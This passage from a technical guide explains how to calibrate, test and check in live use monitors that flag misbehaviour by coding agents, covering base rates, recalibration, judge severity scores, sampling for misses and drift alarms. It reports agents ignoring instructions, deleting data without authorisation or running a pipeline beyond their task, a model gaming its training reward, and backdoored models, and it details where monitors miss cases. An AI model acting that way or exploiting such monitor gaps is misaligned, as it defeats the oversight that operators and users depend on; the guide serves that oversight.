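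Severity was bound to be nearly constant because the three thresholds were so low. A miss is by definition an attack that scores below the threshold, so with thresholds of 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, severity could not have been lower than about 0.97, 0.996 and 0.98. The more useful finding is that so many attacks scored below these thresholds, including 53% to 84% of the attacks in the kind of data used to set them.

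The clearest case is one detector's result on scams and misinformation hidden in documents. Biswas calculated an ECE of 0.907 over the attacks alone, but the ECE over all cases was 0.062, which many readers would accept as well calibrated. Only 60 of the 838 cases were attacks, so even a detector that scored every case zero would have had an ECE of 0.072.

This second figure is one minus 0.093, the average score the detector gave to attacks. It is a good warning about misses but a poor measure of calibration, because a calibrated monitor doesn't give every bad case a score of 1. For example, perfectly recalibrating the monitor in the table above would raise its figure from 0.33 to 0.37. Publishing the distribution of scores among positives, next to the reliability diagram for all cases, would give the same warning without the misleading name.

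*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses a related measure for guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The measure is the share of all cases that a model classifies wrongly with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers tested, had a relatively high rate of these errors. When positives are rare, this measure also needs to be calculated separately for positives and negatives, because ten confident misses are only 0.01% of a week's transcripts.

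Some monitors produce almost no intermediate scores. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that reasoned before giving its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, because there were almost no scores between the two extremes for a threshold to separate.

### When misbehaviour is rarer than in the test

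A score that is calibrated on a benchmark can be far off in use, even if the monitor works just as it did in the test. Suppose half of the benchmark transcripts contain misbehaviour, as do 90% of the transcripts scored 0.9. The odds of misbehaviour at that score are 9 to 1. Since the benchmark has as many bad transcripts as harmless ones, a score of 0.9 must be nine times as common among the bad ones.

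In the running example, the odds before anyone looks at the score are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by nine gives 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives it for medical classifiers. If b₀ is the base rate in the test and b is the base rate in use, then

new odds = old odds × [b / (1 − b)] ÷ [b₀ / (1 − b₀)]

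| Score, calibrated where half are positive | Odds in the test | Probability where 1 in 1,000 is positive |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 50% |

The difference between confidence scores of 0.99 and 0.999 hardly matters on the benchmark, but in use an alert scored 0.99 is probably false, while one scored 0.999 has an even chance of being real. A tester would need hundreds of top-scoring benchmark cases to tell the two apart.

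The formula assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of positives and negatives change but each group looks the same as before. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* (2019) gives the example of a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same.

Benchmarks for monitors often break this assumption because developers choose hard cases. The monitor in the running example flags 60% of subtle positives and 20.5% of hard negatives. On an even mix of those two groups, 75% of its flags would be correct, and the formula would convert this to 0.3% for real traffic. The true precision is 8.3%, nearly 30 times as high, because most real transcripts are much easier to classify. With a benchmark of obvious positives and ordinary negatives, the formula would give 16%, which is too high.

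Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested a correction of this kind, which estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores, on language models that judge whether an answer is right. The correction improved the probabilities in simulations where only the base rate changed. When the judges moved between real tasks, such as from maths to summarising, it worsened the Brier score in 49% of cases and on average. All the other methods tested improved the average Brier score.

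Changes in what the cases look like are also harder to correct for than changes in the base rate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied a system that makes only the decisions it can certify as reliable and abstains from the rest. When the share of unfamiliar requests rose to 30%, the system's precision fell to 75%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then decided only 45.5% of cases. Reweighting the inputs did not help when the relation between inputs and correct answers changed. After a small change of this kind, fresh labels restored precision, but the system made about half as many decisions. After a larger change, it abstained from every case.

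### Recalibrating on fresh labels

Recalibration fits a new mapping from scores to probabilities, using labelled cases from the population where the monitor will run. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

new score = σ(a × log(s / (1 − s)) + b)

Here s is the old score and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, while b moves all scores up or down. The base-rate correction above is the special case where a is 1 and b is about −6.9. Temperature scaling is the special case where b is 0. It can correct overconfidence, but it can't adjust for a new base rate because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

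Isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of positives observed at that score, and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher score has a lower share. In the binned table, it would change 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.9 to 0.8 and leave the other scores unchanged. Because it doesn't assume a particular curve, it can fit chance patterns when there is little data. For example, if the three highest-scoring cases all happen to be positive, it will give a probability of 100% to any later case that scores as high.

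Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the ranking of cases, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties, so neither can fix a monitor that ranks cases badly. The developer also has to test the new probabilities on cases not used for fitting and adjust the decision threshold to suit them. Afrin and Shihab found that Platt scaling raised decision cost from 0.507 to 0.728 when the threshold stayed at 0.5, because it pushed many scores below that point.

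A few labels from the new population can calibrate scores better than many from the old one. Afrin and Shihab tested eight judges on eight kinds of task, fitting calibration mappings on one task and applying them to another. Platt scaling fitted on the old task worsened the Brier score in 34% of 448 transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on only 16 labelled answers from the new task. The judges were small models and each final test had just 24 answers, so individual results are noisy, but the advantage of new labels also appeared with answers from a second model.

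Recalibrating a monitor of rare misbehaviour takes more than sixteen randomly chosen transcripts, because all sixteen would almost certainly be harmless. In the running example, the developer could label all 1,089 flagged transcripts from one week and a random 2,000 of the other 98,911, giving each of the 2,000 a weight of about 49 in the fitting. The flagged transcripts would include 90 positives, enough to recalibrate the high scores. The low scores would remain uncertain because the 2,000 would probably contain no positives.

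Recalibration sometimes reduces calibration error only slightly. For Llama Guard, an early guard model from Meta, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which chatbot had written the text. Temperature scaling reduced the average only from 31.7% to 29.0%. It worked better for a guard model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, where a single temperature cut the ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

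Privacy rules may prevent anyone from labelling real traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) addressed this by training separate models to predict whether a guard model's decision was correct, then testing them on data sets left out of training. The predictions were useful for ranking decisions, but their calibration could get worse on the new data. At the best settings, an operator could keep 37.5% to 52% of the decisions, with a 15% error rate among those kept.

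No method can remove the need for labels without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary populations in which every case looks identical. A quarter of the cases are positive in one population and three quarters in the other. Without labels, the two can't be told apart, so any procedure that uses only unlabelled data must give the same probability in both and be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

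### A language model's stated confidence

The easiest way to get a probability from a prompted monitor is to ask for one, but nothing guarantees that the number the model gives matches how often it is right.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by asking them to choose the correct answer from a pair and state their confidence. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 to 74 percentage points. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, with an ECE of 39 points. Its ECE rose to 47 points when confidence was measured by how often it gave the same answer over ten runs, and to 45 when measured by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. A model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that it is right.

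An easy test can make an overconfident model look calibrated. A model that always claims to be 95% sure will look perfectly calibrated on any test where it is right 95% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues found that one judge's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 on the easier RewardBench and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. Probes trained on the judges' activations were better calibrated on JudgeBench for all six of the main models, but usually worse on RewardBench because they were too cautious. It therefore makes sense to check a monitor's stated confidence separately on easy and hard cases.

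Newer models can do fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having seen a particular object or place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. It was overconfident mainly on questions about physical scenes and exact words in books.

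Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among the four options with 25% confidence each time. They weren't necessarily all badly calibrated, because a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is well calibrated but scores 0.25. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it should be read alongside the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The questions were also unrelated to monitoring, so a good result on them is only a reason to test a model's confidence on transcripts.

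Stated confidence also depends on the prompt's wording. Afrin and Shihab found that the share of unusable answers ranged from 2% to 11% across prompts that meant the same thing. A developer who changes the prompt therefore has to retest the stated confidence.

### Severity scores and the Apollo study

Many prompted monitors give a severity score instead of a probability. The largest of the recent comparisons is Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), published in July, which tested 16 language models on 2,904 trajectories (records of coding-agent sessions). Apollo took real sessions and had a language model insert failures of five kinds:

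- exposed passwords and other credentials
- ignored instructions
- exposed personal data
- deletions that the user had not authorised
- broader safety and security problems, such as exploitable code

Another filter removed trajectories that looked implausible. Each judge read a whole trajectory and used a rubric to score its severity from 1 to 10. The judge was told which kind of failure to grade, but not what had been inserted or where.

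Apollo measured two kinds of agreement with its reference scores. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the judge puts the trajectories in the same order as the reference scores, where 1 means the order is identical. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's score and the reference score. If the reference scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a judge gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the MAE is 2.5. A judge like this could be used to pick out the worst 50 trajectories for review, but it would fail under a rule that sends everything scored 7 or more to a person, because it gives a 4 to a trajectory that should get an 8.

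Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single model for ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, and GPT-5.5 was the best for absolute scores, with an MAE of 0.90 points. Among the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score high and Claude models low. In one trajectory, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it a 7, Opus 4.8 a 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 2, partly because the pipeline had finished without errors.

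In another trajectory, which had a reference score of 2, an agent committed a website token that is public by design. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the trajectory a 1, GPT-5.5 a 7 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano an 8. With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both trajectories and Sonnet 4.6 would flag neither, although both used the same rubric. A company that changes its monitor's model therefore can't keep the old threshold without testing it. Among the types of failure, unauthorised deletions were the easiest for nearly every judge to score, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most.

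Averaging scores from different models worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model. Repeated runs average out random variation but don't correct a consistent bias. If a judge scores 2 points too low, the average of ten runs will still be 2 points too low, but averaging its scores with those of a judge that scores 2 points too high removes the error. Models from the same company often made similar errors, with correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models, so the best combinations used models from several companies. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together reached a correlation of 0.91 and a mean absolute error of 0.85. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92. Apollo chose these combinations on the same trajectories it used to score them, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

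A pair of cheap models often did better than one run of an expensive model. Apollo's recommended cheap pair costs $0.044 per trajectory, and Opus 4.8 costs $0.42. For the 100,000 weekly transcripts in the running example, that is $4,400 a week for the pair and $42,000 for Opus 4.8. Reasoning before answering helped small models considerably but made little difference to the strongest ones, perhaps because the required format already made every judge explain its score in detail.

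The main weakness, as Apollo acknowledges, is circularity, because language models also produced the reference scores used to test the judges. Several models scored, reviewed and corrected them. These models had an advantage over the judges because they knew which failure had been inserted, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as they do still gets credit for them. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any model agreed with the reference. Apollo's staff adjusted the process until its scores matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. This is good evidence that the scores seem reasonable to the people who designed the rubric, but not that other experts would agree. Only 45 trajectories had a reference score of 10, so the study provides little information about the most serious failures.

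The study measures agreement on severity, so a score of 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of misbehaviour, even if the MAE is low. A judge might be certain about a trivial failure and unsure about a catastrophic one. To attach probabilities to the scores, a developer would have to label real transcripts at each score and calculate the share that contain misbehaviour. That share would depend on how common misbehaviour is in real use, which can't be estimated from Apollo's trajectories because Apollo chose which failures to insert.

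### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each case instead of a probability, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a monitor, the set might be "harmless", "misbehaviour" or both.

Suppose the developer has 99 labelled transcripts. For each one, they calculate how surprising the true label was (one minus the probability the monitor gave it), then sort the 99 results. The 90th smallest becomes the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, the set for a new transcript includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A transcript scored 0.9 for misbehaviour gets only the "misbehaviour" label, while one scored 0.5 gets both labels, so the monitor effectively abstains.

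The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probabilities. The new transcript is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90. The guarantee holds even if the monitor's own probabilities are badly calibrated. Those probabilities affect only how often the set is small enough to be useful.

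Intervals that reliably include the true rating can still be too wide to be useful. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 90% intervals around language models' ratings of text on a scale from 1 to 5. On one set of reasoning problems, a standard method's intervals included the true rating 95% of the time, but their average width was 3.5 points on a scale that spans only 4. On summaries rated for consistency, the same method's intervals were 1.15 points wide and included the true rating about as often.

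The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it has the same weakness as plain accuracy when positives are rare. In the running example, labelling every transcript harmless would satisfy a 90% guarantee. The developer can instead set a separate cutoff for positives, which guarantees coverage among them. A 90% guarantee of this kind requires at least nine labelled positives. The method is closely related to the certified thresholds used to limit false alarms.

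Even an average guarantee fails when new cases differ from the ones used for calibration. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), language models answered questions after seeing other models' answers. When the other models unanimously gave a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74% on the same questions. Among questions where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. A developer who calibrates a monitor on its own and then lets it read other monitors' verdicts would need to recalibrate it with those verdicts included.

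## Checking the monitor in live use

A test result applies to the traffic, the monitored model and the version of the monitor that the developer tested. All three can change once the monitor is in use.

### Why a test result may not carry over

New customers can raise the false positive rate (FPR) even if the monitor's error rate on each kind of transcript stays the same. The monitor in the running example flags 20.5% of hard negatives but only 0.5% of other harmless transcripts. If a security firm signs up and the number of hard negatives doubles from 2,500 to 5,000 a week while total traffic stays the same, false alarms rise from 999 to about 1,500 a week. New tasks had a similar effect in Gao's audit, where thresholds meant to limit the FPR to 10% produced an FPR of nearly 20%.

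Longer inputs can push misbehaviour past the point where a program cuts off the transcript, or dilute it in a probe's average score. Changed settings can disable a monitor without a visible error. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models to score prompts with a limit of 16 output tokens. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the tokens. If the surrounding program replaces an empty reply with a default score, the monitor appears to be working.

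An update to the monitored model can affect a monitor's accuracy as much as an update to the monitor itself. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the language model Mistral Large judge whether two smaller models had answered biology questions correctly. Fiedler measured the judge by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers to the same questions. Activation probes are probably even more sensitive to such updates, because each probe reads the internal numbers of a particular model.

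Changes to a monitor's prompt or underlying model need the same caution. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to diagnose faults in recommender systems. Its engineers keep every version of their prompts and compare results with past baselines before they upgrade a model.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the monitor scores live traffic but nothing acts on its flags. The developer records how many transcripts it flags for each customer, how long it takes and how often its reply is empty or unreadable.

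The first figure to check is the share of transcripts the monitor flags. Based on its test results, the monitor in the running example should flag about 1.1%. If it flags 2% instead, misbehaviour may be about eleven times as common as expected, or the FPR may be nearly twice as high. Reading 50 random flags would usually show which, because about 25 would be real misbehaviour in the first case and about two in the second.

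A silent trial can't show how an agent responds when the monitor blocks a command, so the developer should next turn on blocking for a small share of traffic. Since the new monitor doesn't protect anyone during the silent trial, any existing monitor should keep running, and staff should act on serious cases they find.

OpenAI has tried a related method on new models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Language models with fixed instructions then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same graders on the model's real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release.

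The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how tools behaved. If the environments had matched, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is a good reason to run a silent trial inside the real system instead of on a copy. The trial should also last several weeks, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models.

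The comparison tests predictions about the model, though, not the accuracy of the graders. A grader that misses half of all cases would do so both before and after release, so the two rates could still agree.

### The trap of reviewing only flags

Once the monitor is in use, reviewers will naturally start with the transcripts it flags. If they read all 1,089 flagged in a week and confirm 90, they can calculate the monitor's precision and get a good estimate of its FPR. The FPR estimate is good because the 999 false alarms came from nearly 100,000 harmless transcripts, and the number of harmless transcripts hardly changes whether the monitor missed ten bad ones or 300.

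If there are too many flags to read, software can help reviewers decide where to start. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks alarms for human review, but cautions that a high rank does not certify an alarm as safe. The top-ranked flags aren't typical of all flags, so the developer needs a separate random sample to estimate precision.

Reviewing flags gives no information about the true positive rate (TPR). If reviewers confirm 90 flags, the monitor's TPR is 90% if it missed 10 bad transcripts, but 9% if it missed 900.

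Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts puts only a loose limit on the number of misses. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 98,911 and find no misbehaviour, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of unflagged transcripts could still contain it, which is about 300 misses. The TPR could then be as low as 90 / (90 + 300), or about 23%.

A monitor with a TPR of 90% would usually get this uninformative result. It misses ten transcripts a week, and a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 90% of the time. To show that the TPR is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 12,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a miss. At ten minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours.

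### Sampling towards high scores

Misses are often more common just below the threshold, so it makes sense to read more transcripts there. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contain eight of the ten misses, and the other 96,911 contain two. If reviewers read 500 random transcripts from each group instead of 1,000 from the whole set, their chance of finding at least one miss rises from about 10% to about 90%.

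The developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Reviewers read a quarter of the high-scoring group, so each miss they find there counts as four. If they find two, the estimate is eight misses in that group.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It measures what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

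views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. The system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so the risk score affects which items get labels but doesn't bias the estimate. For transcripts, the developer could leave out the views. With ε at 0.01, a transcript scored 0.6 would be about 30 times as likely to enter the sample as one scored 0.01, and would count for a thirtieth as much.

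Weighted sampling does not rule out confident misses. In the example above, finding nothing among 500 low-scoring transcripts would still allow about 580 misses in that group. In the rare case that reviewers did find one, it would count as 194 misses and greatly inflate the estimate. To look for confident misses, the developer can select transcripts using a different monitor's scores or check incidents that users report. Both methods can find new kinds of failure, but user reports can't give a miss rate because nobody knows how likely each incident was to be reported.

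### Planted test cases

Developers can also check for misses by adding transcripts with known misbehaviour to the live stream. If a developer plants 50 in a week and the monitor flags 45, the estimated TPR is 90%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96%. This takes far less work than searching for natural misses, but the result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the developer planted.

Planting known bad transcripts among the unflagged ones can also show how many the reviewers overlook. The calculation of 300 possible misses assumed that they overlook none. If they overlook half, there could be about 590 misses even if they find none in 1,000 transcripts, and the TPR could be as low as 13%.

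The number of planted cases can change how people judge the rest. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which the rarity of positives systematically distorts human judgement. The study treats the share of positives among training and feedback items as something the organisation can choose. A developer should therefore keep that share steady when comparing one month's review with the next. Planted transcripts must also look like real ones, and the developer must remove them from the week's totals.

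### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

A company may want to know how often its agents misbehave, including the cases its monitor misses. The flagged share, 1.089% in the running example, is a poor answer because most flags are false alarms. If θ is the true share of bad transcripts, then

flagged share = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

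true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, this gives 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is correct. But when misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the FPR changes the result a lot.

| FPR assumed | Estimated share of bad transcripts |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.66% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.2% | −0.13% |

A negative result shows that the assumed FPR is too high for the flagged share. The developer shouldn't round the result up to zero and report that there is no misbehaviour. An error in the TPR matters much less. If the TPR were 70% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.13%.

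The same problem affects Pinterest's system, where a language model labels the sampled content. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the share of views going to violating content and the labeller's FPR are both 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. They apply the correction when the labeller's FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They also treat any unusual rise as suspect until experts have checked the items that contributed most to it.

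### Intervals that include the uncertainty in the error rates

The developer knows the FPR and TPR only from a limited number of labelled cases, and the interval for the true rate should reflect that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide one that does. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

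where p is the flagged share among n transcripts, m₀ is the number of labelled harmless transcripts and m₁ is the number of labelled bad ones. The three terms in the brackets come from the uncertainty in the flagged share, the FPR and the TPR. Small adjustments improve the interval when there are few labels.

With the earlier test of 3,000 harmless and 300 bad transcripts, the interval for the share of bad transcripts in the running example is 0% to 0.48%, which means anywhere from almost none to nearly 500 a week. About 97% of the variance in this estimate comes from the estimated false positive rate.

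Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the labelling budget. When both error rates are low, the interval is shortest if

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(FPR / miss rate)

In the running example, the developer should label about 29 harmless transcripts for each bad one. This ratio depends on the monitor's error rates, which are unknown at first, so Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them from a small pilot, for example with ten cases of each type. Ten is too few for this monitor, because ten harmless transcripts would usually produce no false alarms. The ratio is also meant only for estimating how common misbehaviour is, so a developer who needs a precise TPR should label more bad transcripts.

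In simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 90% and specificity 70%, the 95% intervals corrected for the judge's errors contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values where its false positives and false negatives cancelled out. On real human votes comparing chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

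When misbehaviour is rare, it can be better to measure its rate directly from human labels than to use those labels to correct a judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues show that when a judge makes both kinds of error equally often, correction beats human labelling alone only if the error rate is low enough. At a base rate of 0.1%, their condition requires both error rates to be below about 0.1%.

### Prediction-powered inference

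Prediction-powered inference starts with human labels on a random sample of traffic and uses the monitor's flags on all the traffic to improve the estimate. A refined version, PPI++, calculates

share bad in the sample + λ × (share flagged in all traffic − share flagged in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain unusually many flagged transcripts, it probably contains unusually many bad ones too, so the second term lowers the estimate. The method chooses λ to reduce the variance. In the running example, the best value is about 0.08, because only about one flag in twelve is correct. With that value, the monitor's flags would reduce the variance by only about 7% compared with human labels alone. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives too much weight to flags that are mostly wrong and would make the variance about ten times as large.

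The methods give very different intervals for the running example.

| Method | Human labels | Estimate and 95% interval | Main assumption |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Correct the flagged share | 3,000 harmless and 300 bad test cases | 0.10% (0% to 0.48%) | Both error rates from the test still hold |
| Label a random sample | 3,300 transcripts, 3 of them bad | 0.09% (0.02% to 0.27%) | Reviewers label correctly |
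| PPI++ on that sample | The same 3,300 | Similar, about 4% narrower | The sample is random |
| Review every flag, then divide by the TPR | 1,089 flags, plus 300 bad test cases | 0.10% (0.08% to 0.12%) | The TPR from the test still holds |

The last method works best here because reviewing the flags removes the false alarms from the calculation. But it can't detect a fall in the TPR. If the monitor caught only half of bad transcripts, 90 confirmed flags would mean 180 bad transcripts, yet the estimate would still be about 100. A random sample doesn't depend on the monitor's error rates, so it is a useful check even though its interval is wider.

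If reviewers can't read every flag, the choice between PPI++ and the Rogan-Gladen correction depends on where the labels come from. PPI++ is better when the labels come from a random sample of the traffic in question. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which methods of this type have a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Fiedler also finds that PPI++ holds up better when the judge is poor.

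The Rogan-Gladen correction is preferable when the labels come from a test whose base rate differs from that in live use, as long as the error rates still apply. The earlier test contains 300 bad transcripts, and the monitor flags 300 transcripts in total, 270 correctly and 30 by mistake. Because these totals are equal, the original form of prediction-powered inference would subtract zero and give an estimate that 1.089% of live transcripts are bad, which is eleven times the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues where only the base rate changed, the Rogan-Gladen correction was the only method tested that remained unbiased.

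Reusing old error rates is riskier when comparing two versions of an agent. Suppose the monitor flags 1.3% of transcripts from an updated agent. Correcting with the old FPR of 1% gives an estimated misbehaviour rate of 0.34%, more than three times the old agent's rate. But if the new agent's style has raised the FPR to 1.25%, the true rate is about 0.06%, and the update has reduced misbehaviour. Fiedler found a similar reversal on real data, where a confidence interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The developer needs labels for each version to avoid this error.

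If labels are very scarce, the developer can also restrict the error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that this reduces variance, especially when labels are few, but introduces a small bias.

### Drift alarms

Human review takes time, so developers may also want an automatic alarm for changes in traffic. Leong tested one that compares a safety classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier scores. At each score value, it calculates the share of recent scores and the share of earlier scores that are at or below that value. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, and the alarm goes off when this statistic passes a threshold. For example, if 90% of earlier scores were at or below 0.1 but only 60% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3.

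The experiment ran 800 tests, with 20 random repetitions for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window lengths. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. A detection counted only if the alarm came after the switch and no alarm went off in a matching stream without the change. The method succeeded in 694 tests, or 86.8%. The alarm eventually went off in every changed stream, so all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the switch or in the unchanged stream.

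Depending on the classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, each only 500 prompts long, set off a false alarm. At the same rate, the 100,000 weekly transcripts in the running example would produce roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a week, so the developer would need a stricter threshold.

Leong points out that these results show how well the method detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. One of the changes was meant to hide harmful text inside long harmless passages, but the test program cut each text off after 1,000 characters. For 200 of the 300 texts, the classifier received only the harmless part, and the alarm still went off. The method can also miss a real loss of accuracy. If agents start misbehaving in a way that the monitor scores near zero, the scores will look much like those of harmless traffic.

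The switch in the main experiment was also abrupt and complete. In a simulation with one classifier, the changed prompts had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the method detected them 80% of the time. A rise in misbehaviour from 0.1% to 1% of transcripts would be far too small for the method to detect.

Ordinary variety in traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and code, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

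A monitor may still distinguish good cases from bad ones even when its threshold no longer works. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) studied a monitor for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Many AI services use a small draft model to propose the next few tokens and a larger model to accept or reject them. When a backdoor activates, the larger model usually rejects far more of the proposals, so a low acceptance rate is a warning sign.

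Wen and colleagues tested this signal on four kinds of prompt. The AUROC was 0.979 for chat, 1.000 for maths, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summaries, so the signal still worked on all four. But the average acceptance rate on harmless prompts ranged from about 0.83 for maths to 0.68 for summaries. A threshold of 0.70 would be well below the maths average but above the average for summaries, where it would probably flag a large share of harmless prompts. Wen and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on recent traffic and updating them as the workload changes, which takes much less work than building a new monitor.

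### When to retest

A drift alarm should lead to a check with fresh labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a system that responds to an alarm on a safety classifier by collecting labels and trying to repair the classifier. The system could try up to four times, with 300 labels each time, and it succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes of drift. With more labels it succeeded in 87, but the other 13 failed however many labels were available. A developer therefore needs a plan for when the repair doesn't work.

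Regular checks are needed too, because some failures don't trigger an alarm. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of social bias against homeless people, requires a new audit of its text classifier whenever the model, prompt or list of categories changes, and at least every quarter if the labels feed a public dashboard. For the running example, the rule might look like this.

| Event | Response |
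|---|---|
| New model, prompt or threshold in the monitor | Repeat the full test, then run a silent trial |
| New version of the coding agent | Label transcripts from the new version and measure both error rates again |
| Drift alarm, or an unusual number of flags | Read random flags and a weighted sample of unflagged transcripts |
| A confirmed miss of a serious incident | Find the cause and search for similar cases |
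| Three months without a retest | Label a new random sample and plant new test cases |

The developer should use past weeks to define an "unusual number" of flags. If transcripts were independent, chance alone would typically move the weekly total of 1,089 flags by about 33 in either direction. Real totals vary more because one customer's project can set off dozens of flags.

The rule should also state what happens if the monitor fails. For example, if the TPR on the planted cases falls below 80%, the company might return to human approval for deletions until a corrected version passes the full test. It is best to settle this before the monitor goes live and people come to depend on the time it saves.

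## Reporting results and judging someone else's claim

A company that has tested its monitor carefully still has to convince customers and regulators who didn't see the tests. They often get little more than a percentage, so the report behind it should let them check where it came from. In 2025, the FTC traced the 98% figure that Workado advertised for its AI-text detector back to the original test.

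### The test behind "98% accurate"
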